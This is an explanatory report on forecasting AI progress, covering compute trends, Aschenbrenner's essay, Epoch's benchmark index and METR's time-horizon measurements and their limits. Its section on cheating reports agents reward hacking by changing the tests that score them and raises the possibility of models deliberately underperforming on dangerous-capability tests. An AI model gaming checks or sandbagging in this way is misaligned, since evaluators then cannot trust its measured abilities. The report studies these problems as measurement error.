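The weakest inputs are the human handicap of 53 and the required length of text, which both came from polls of colleagues. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the handicap by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. That would make the estimate of imitation more precise, but imitation has become a less useful target. Developers now get much of their models' research ability from reinforcement learning on tasks, and a model can prove a theorem even if its prose is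 easy to recognise. The bound may well be correct but far above the compute anyone needs. 2025 passed without transformative AI, but this is only slight evidence against the forecast, which gave it a 10% chance.

### Situational Awareness

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts progress without a compute requirement. It counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained between GPT-2 and GPT-4, estimates how many more the next four years would add, and concludes that ability should improve by about as much again.

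| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Four years after GPT-4 (to end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Better use of models | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The last row is what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", or removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include letting it reason step by step, giving it tools and extending its memory. He did not convert these gains into a fixed number of orders of magnitude, but he thought they were about as important as the gains in the other rows. On METR's agent tasks of the time, GPT-4 scored 5% as a raw text predictor, 20% at its release, and nearly 40% with later training and better scaffolds.

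He thought the largest remaining gain would come from letting models think for longer. At the time, models could use a few hundred tokens coherently, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude in training, so four orders of magnitude more thinking might replace about three of training.

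Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would produce models that could do the work of an AI researcher, and he called this "strikingly plausible" by 2027. His date depends entirely on this comparison to translate effective compute into ability, and the comparison is by far the weakest part of his argument. He admits that comparing AI with people is difficult and flawed. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but still lose track of a task that a twelve-year-old would finish. Nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a high-schooler from a researcher, and there is no reason to expect the same number that separates a preschooler from a high-schooler.

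The series's forecasts of inputs have been fairly accurate. It expected compute and algorithms to each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, which together make tenfold annual growth, very close to the 10.7 that Crox found. It also expected the largest training cluster to draw about a gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts in November, though Anthropic may not use the entire site for a single training run. Individual models followed the trend less closely. By public estimates in mid-2025, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had used two to three times less compute than the trend implied, while xAI's Grok 3 had used about twice as much.

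Some forecasts of ability held up too. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the best score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was about 60% when Aschenbrenner predicted that models would solve the benchmark within a generation or two. The best score was above 94% by May 2026. Reasoning models, which think for longer, arrived within months of his essay. He also forecast AI that can fully do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, which has not arrived yet.

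### Putting ability on the same scale

A measured score gives forecasters a better way to track AI progress than comparing models to schoolchildren. Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the ECI, comes from a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. An AI model earns a high score by doing well on benchmarks where other strong models score poorly. Because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same models, the ECI can compare two models that never took the same test, and it can keep rising after models reach the top score on any one benchmark.

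The AI Futures Project assumes that the ECI rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. In August 2026 it set the leading score at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each tenfold increase adds 15 points, and a hundredfold increase would raise the score from 161 to 191. If growth slowed to a tripling each year, the same 30-point gain would take about four years instead of two.

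This assumption is convenient but partly circular. Effective compute is the amount of compute that would have produced the same ability with older methods, so nobody can calculate it without first choosing a measure of ability. The project acknowledges this, and adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability looks increasingly doubtful. For example, ability jumped from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, so a forecaster can keep o3 on the line only by crediting the whole gain to "effective compute".

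The index also has no score that marks the level of human researchers. A model that scored 191 would do much better on hard benchmarks than today's models, but forecasters would still need other evidence to tell whether it could run a research programme. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons, coding uplift and revenue for this. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI.

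### Chips, electricity, money and data

All of these forecasts assume that inputs will keep growing at about their recent rates. The standard analysis of whether they can is Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. A run of that size would use about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and would continue the existing trend to the end of the decade. Epoch expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest limits.

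Two years later, construction has kept pace. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 300,000 by June 2025, and it has grown well beyond that since. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, or almost exactly half an order of magnitude.

Electricity will get harder to find. New Carlisle already draws more than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. If capacity kept doubling every seven months and chips became no more efficient, the largest project would need 30 gigawatts by the autumn of 2029. Epoch AI (2025) puts that at 5% of the average load on the American grid, 2.5% of China's and 90% of Britain's. More efficient chips would delay that date, and a company can spread a training run over several sites. So the United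 States could probably supply the power in principle, but it would need new power plants. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold their production through 2027 and waiting times have reached six years, so a company that wants a turbine in 2030 may already be too late to order one.

Money looks like a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware, and expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost over $100 billion when complete. Quartz (2026) reports that capital investments by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft totalled $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, with projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Those projections imply that growth will slow from 84% in 2025 to between 45% and 70% in 2026. If growth continued at the middle of that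 range, the four companies would still spend about $4 trillion in 2030 alone. Quartz also cites McKinsey's estimate that the whole industry will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres by 2030. Investors could fund the faster path if AI revenue kept multiplying, so the compute forecast depends on the commercial success of the models it is supposed to predict.

Chip factories have expanded along with demand, but some components are in short supply. In 2025 the worst shortage was in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. The Korean manufacturer SK Hynix had sold almost all of its production for the year.

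Data is the hardest of the four to judge. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. *Situational Awareness* put Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, at about 30 trillion tokens after deduplication, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the essay cites research in which the benefit had almost vanished by the sixteenth repetition. Sixteen passes over 30 trillion tokens would give only 480 trillion. Scaling up Chinchilla's recipe on web text alone therefore can't keep training runs growing on trend through 2030.

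Aschenbrenner anticipated this and called it the "data wall". He expected developers to get past it by making models learn more from each text, much as a student works through a few pages of a textbook and then tries the exercises, and by having models generate their own practice. Developers seem to have found ways around the data wall so far, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026 and Patel and Han found that better data has improved efficiency more than better models have. But it remains a source of uncertainty. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project notes that the group's model assumes progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, and he guesses that modelling data separately would make his forecasts somewhat later.

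### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Limits on compute could also slow the growth of time horizons, because horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large the effect would be.

Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as companies spend compute on experiments. In terms of yearly growth rates,

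growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate *g*, the horizon grows at *s*(1 + *r*)*g*. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows too. Whitfill and colleagues estimated *s* by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stayed the same. They found a value of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts *r* at about 0.95. With these values, the horizon grows at roughly 0.9 times the rate of compute, in line with the nearly parallel trends in OpenAI's own data.

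They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. The Llama and Qwen data also weakly suggested that each extra order of magnitude of compute yields less improvement than the one before. When the model includes these diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

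The model rests on a very strong, openly stated assumption that only compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out the possibility that automated researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference (halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%), but adding millions of AI researchers would make a larger one. Kwa and colleagues had also expected limits on compute to slow the trend, but only somewhat, because they thought companies would respond by investing more in algorithms.

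These dates are now outdated. From the 27-hour horizons of November 2026, even a seven-month doubling time would produce a one-month horizon by mid-2028, about when OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow. Slower compute growth could still delay longer horizons. The 3.6-month trend reaches the target of one hundred work-years in the autumn of 2030, but if the doubling time rose to 7.2 months at the start of 2029, that date would move to the middle of 2032.

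The recent acceleration also fits poorly with the theory itself. Horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months while the largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven, so horizons now seem to be growing about twice as fast as compute. Capacity at one site is only a rough proxy for the compute a company uses for research and training, but the gap is large. Something other than compute has probably been raising horizons, so a slowdown in compute might slow their growth less than the model predicts.

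### How fast algorithms improve, and whether the gains depend on scale

Cotra's forecast went wrong on algorithmic progress, which is still poorly estimated. Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude a year is a factor of 3.2, and Epoch's, which Crox used, is 3. Whitfill and colleagues used a different method, calculating how much of the growth in METR's horizons compute could not explain, and arrived at about 3.5. The three figures are close, but that is little reassurance because Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from a factor of about 2 a year to about 37. If compute itself grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year at the low end of that interval and more than a hundredfold at the high end.

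Repeating the calculation with the newer doubling time of 3.6 months and the other inputs unchanged gives algorithmic gains of roughly 40 times a year, which is hard to believe. More likely, the relation between compute and horizons that held for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 does not hold for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

Part of the trouble is that an algorithm may not have a single efficiency gain to measure. The switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' is a good example, because its effect can be calculated with the corrected Chinchilla formula. Suppose two developers start with the same one-billion-parameter model, trained on 20 billion tokens of text, and then scale up. One follows Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice and puts most of the extra compute into a larger model, while the other follows Hoffmann and colleagues and increases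 model size and data in equal proportion.

| Compute, relative to the starting model | Saving from the better method |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 22 times |

At a million times the starting compute, the better method cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 22, but a researcher who tested it with little compute would conclude that it barely matters.

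Not every improvement depends on scale. A program that removes wasted arithmetic may save the same share of compute at any model size. But to the extent that gains depend on scale, the usual practice of multiplying the growth of compute by a separate growth rate for algorithms is misleading. Some of what forecasters have recorded as algorithmic progress happened because companies were building larger models, and it would fade if they stopped. A slowdown in compute growth would then reduce effective compute by more than the usual multiplication suggests, even if researchers kept having good ideas at the same rate. It would also make the best ideas harder to recognise, because the experiments that could reveal their value need a lot of compute.

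## Time horizons: how they are measured and how fast they have grown

Forecasts based on compute depend on a guess about how much compute an AI researcher would need. METR's time horizon avoids that guess by measuring what AI agents can already do. Premise 4, that the horizon will keep doubling, rests almost entirely on METR's measurements. These are good evidence of how fast AI is improving at software tasks but weaker evidence of how capable any single model is, because many of the errors shift every model's horizon in the same direction, which leaves the growth rate nearly unchanged.

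### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 were new tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as identifying which file is a shell script. These short tasks made it possible to measure models from before 2023. A program scores every task.

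To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as possible. They had about five years of experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The original study used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

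Each AI agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's more recent evaluations. Every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at the human level. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's passes and failures:

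probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task for people, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A computer finds the values of *h* and β that best match the results. Each task in a large family of similar tasks counts for less, so that the family does not dominate the estimate.

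### A worked example: GPT-5

METR's original estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two points are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. At 25 minutes the formula must give 80%, so (25/137)^β must equal 1/4, which makes β about 0.81. The curve then predicts these success rates:

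| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should fail about one in ten ten-minute tasks and complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that a user can safely hand over every task shorter than that.

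The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours (close to GPT-5's horizon), the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Much of the variation that the curve models as chance is a fixed difference between tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks of similar length that it can't.

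Extending the curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. One of the study's main authors estimates, in a METR note on the method's limits, that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%. The 80% horizon has a milder version of this problem. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. Improving at very long tasks can therefore flatten an agent's curve and lower its 80% horizon.

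A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. An agent also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

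### The trend up to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated their seven-month doubling time by fitting a straight line to the leading models' horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. The estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The line starts in 2019 with GPT-2, whose two-second horizon was nearly twelve doublings below o3's. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

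o3 was already further above the line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that progress had sped up. In August 2025, Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He saw this as somewhat faster progress than before, but he had thought a much larger jump possible, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by that summer.

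METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 of the models again and compared the growth rates:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
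| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run rate did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The recent doubling times became about a fifth shorter, mostly because the tasks changed. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes, which made the recent trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

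Both sets of tasks show acceleration since 2023, so the case for it is fairly strong, but its size is uncertain. The fastest rates come from the shortest periods, in which a few models determine the slope. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated roughly tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of compute spending.

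### Running out of long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. By then the estimates had become very imprecise, because the best models could do most of the tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. The set had 19 software tasks longer than that, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

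This is called saturation, and it affects a horizon more than an ordinary benchmark score. Suppose a model passes half of the 16-hour tasks, which makes its horizon 16 hours. If its curve is as shallow as GPT-5's, passing 60% of them would imply a horizon of 26 hours, and 70% would imply 45 hours. With only ten such tasks, each step is one more task solved. The actual fit uses results from tasks of every length, which steadies it somewhat, but when a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to half.

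METR's error bars show the effect. METR calculates them by resampling its task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve, and repeating this thousands of times.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

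Technical choices also matter more near the top of the range. The fitting procedure includes regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the regularization. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

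The growth rate is more certain than any of these horizons. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so a set with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's measured horizon. Such an error moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope much. Because difficulty varies, small differences between models also mean little. METR has estimated o3's horizon at 110, 94 and 121 minutes in different analyses, all well within the error bars.

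### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added harder tasks so that it could measure longer time horizons. METR estimates that some would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour horizons and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported come from the tasks with checkable answers. Models remained weaker on the update's more open-ended tests of judgement.

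A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That falls between the two recent doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The update is strong evidence that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continued through most of 2026, but not that progress sped up again. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown, which had not appeared by November, though the prediction also covered 2027.

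The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones, because they come from different tasks and the February estimate for Opus 4.6 could easily have been too high. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or a doubling time of nearly eight months, which would be a sharp slowdown. If Opus 4.6's horizon was actually 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 3.8 months.

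Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler (2026) published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside test of how much METR's results depend on the human times. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the horizons and the growth rate, and tried several ways of handling failed attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons changed much more.

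### How good are the human times?

METR has timed people on most of the short tasks but on few of the long ones. In the original study, researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all 228 tasks lack a valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate. Measuring long tasks is expensive because each attempt takes an expert at least a day, and many attempts fail. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original study, 286 succeeded.

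Random errors in the estimates of human task times matter little. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, and the results barely changed when METR added random errors to the times. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if METR consistently overestimated or underestimated the long tasks, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. For example, if every long task takes half as long as METR thinks, the newest models' horizons are twice as high as they should be while the old models' are correct, so the trend contains one doubling that never happened. One extra doubling hardly changes the growth rate measured over the twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3, but it would badly distort an estimate based on a single year.

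METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average completion times, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours, so leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

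These errors have a modest effect on forecasts when horizons grow this quickly. At 3.6 months per doubling, counting failed attempts brings the date at which AI reaches a given horizon forward by one to two months, and a 2.3-fold error moves it by about four. An error in the doubling time affects forecasts more, and ErnestScribbler found a possible source of such error that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for those tasks are too short relative to the easier ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR's figures show.

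Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but barely changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

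Their version predicted success better on tasks it had not been fitted to. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and moved some estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled the scores, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's line may therefore track rising ability well even where its time estimates are wrong. But the pattern may not hold for longer tasks, because difficulty could level off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, or rise more steeply.

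### Cheating and other sources of error

A program does the scoring, so an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by changing the test that checks its answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*. METR now uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search for suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. For Time Horizon 1.1, it also removed or rewrote some tasks because they were easy to cheat on.

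Cheating that reviewers miss makes a model's measured horizon too long. It would also make growth look too fast if newer models cheat more often or hide it better. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make its measured horizon too short. METR concluded from GPT-5's written reasoning that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done this, but that evidence depends on how accurately the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

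The software around a model also affects its score. When METR moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes are well within the error bars, and repeated runs vary by chance. Still, GPT-4o and o3 did better under Vivaria across the tasks as a whole, by more than chance would explain, and METR suspects that its older scaffold suited them. An agent can also fail just because it uses up its token budget, so METR checks for this before publishing a result.

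The series also has gaps because METR evaluates only the models it has time for. Its public list in September 2026 still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A trend line through the measured models can miss a jump or date it several months late.

### Do very long tasks exist?

METR will soon need even longer tasks, because at the current rate horizons will reach a work-month during 2027. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that the concept will still be useful at that length, because longer tasks are easier to divide among several people. An hour of debugging can't usefully be divided, since each step depends on the one before. A day's work on a small browser game is a little easier to divide, a month-long software project divides quite well, and a year-long one should nearly always be divided. She suspects that most projects that take many months are really collections of tasks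 that take a few weeks each. METR's rule about the thousand mathematics problems would exclude such a collection if its parts were truly independent.

Taken to the extreme, this would mean that agents able to do 80-hour tasks reliably could complete software projects of any size. Some agents would plan and divide the work, others would do the parts, and all would keep detailed records. A horizon measured in years would then add no information about what AI can do. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, much of which the written plan leaves out. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents cost less than people and can handle far more paperwork, so she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

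One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would. A program that takes one engineer a year but a well-organised team three weeks would then count as a three-week task. A mathematical proof that takes one person a year, and that extra colleagues could not speed up, would still count as a one-year task.

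## Whether benchmark horizons carry over to real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, require no knowledge of a particular company and are scored by a program. Little paid work is like that. Premise 5 is that horizons measured on such tasks still reflect what AI can do in real work. METR itself does not think the two are equal, and estimates put real-work horizons anywhere from two to more than a hundred times shorter. Whether this gap is growing matters even more for a forecast, because a growing gap delays later milestones more than earlier ones, while a fixed gap delays them all by the same number of months.

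### Horizons in other kinds of work

Software might be a special case. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tests this by calculating horizons for nine existing benchmarks, most of them in other fields. Many benchmarks have only one published overall score for each model, which isn't enough to fit both the horizon and the slope β of METR's curve. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks and found the horizon that would produce the published score. This method is crude, but on METR's own tasks it gave horizons within a factor of two of the full calculation.

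| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Mathematics therefore looks much like software, but computer use does not. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the difference, since one benchmark's creators found that they caused 75% of the failures they examined. They can't explain all of it, because agents did about as badly on a second benchmark that let them read a web page's underlying code. Physical tasks can be harder still. In a note METR published on the method's limits, one of the time-horizon study's main authors puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

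A time horizon means little for some tasks. Models answer questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short clips, so a video's length is a poor guide to difficulty. More surprisingly, OpenAI found no relation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, although the price should roughly track the hours of work. It is still unclear why.

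AI's short time horizons on clicking and driving tasks only slightly weaken the argument at premise 6, since AI research happens mostly in code and text. They matter more for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has to match experts at nearly everything. METR also points out that the date of full automation, in research or in the wider economy, depends on the last skills AI acquires, and its benchmarks come mostly from fields AI is already good at.

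### Messy tasks and missing context

Even within software, AI does worse when a task resembles ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the situation changes during the work, and whether the worker has to find out what counts as success. The first version of their study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported much lower performance on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result, because no model of the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

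That is a reasonable complaint about how capable the graph made those models look, but a weaker one about the trend, because success on the messier half of the tasks had been rising about as fast as on the tidier half. However, even the messiest tasks in the study were tidier than most jobs. In a workplace, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, the goal may change halfway through a project, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good.

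Automatic scoring can also overstate what an agent has achieved. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but people who reviewed the full submissions found none that a project could accept without changes. Typical problems were missing documentation and too few new tests.

METR designs its tasks so that a skilled newcomer can start immediately, but most employees work on code they already know. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained the code on a handful of jobs from METR's own codebase. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the agents' results were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the staff's. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to work that an experienced member of the team would finish in 7 to 24 minutes.

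Benchmarks are also likely to overstate AI's real ability because developers can use any task a program can score to train models by reinforcement learning. To avoid this in a benchmark scored by a program, METR would need to create more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard with far less money than those companies have. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds, because agents had rarely done as well in real use.

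### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Until recently, little was known about the size of the gap because no company had published success rates for its own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* began to change this in September 2026, and a second report with the same title followed on 18 November.

According to the September report, after a coding agent works on a researcher's task, a second AI system, the classifier, examines the record of the session. It estimates how long the task would have taken a person and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, which could bias the success rate in either direction. The resulting data are more realistic than METR's but less precise, because AI estimates replace both the timed human attempts and the scoring program.

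The November figures count tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but a task could count as a success even if the agent had help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. A researcher might step in to rescue an agent that was going wrong, or only to clarify a vague request. METR's tasks are written carefully enough that they don't need such clarification.

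Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself concluded that humans are still central to AI development.

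METR's curve can turn these percentages into rough horizons. Taking the middle of each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October odds of success were 46 to 54 on the shorter tasks and 35 to 65 on the longer ones. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplied the odds by 0.63. In March, doubling the length had cut the odds in half. Extending both curves gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
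|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

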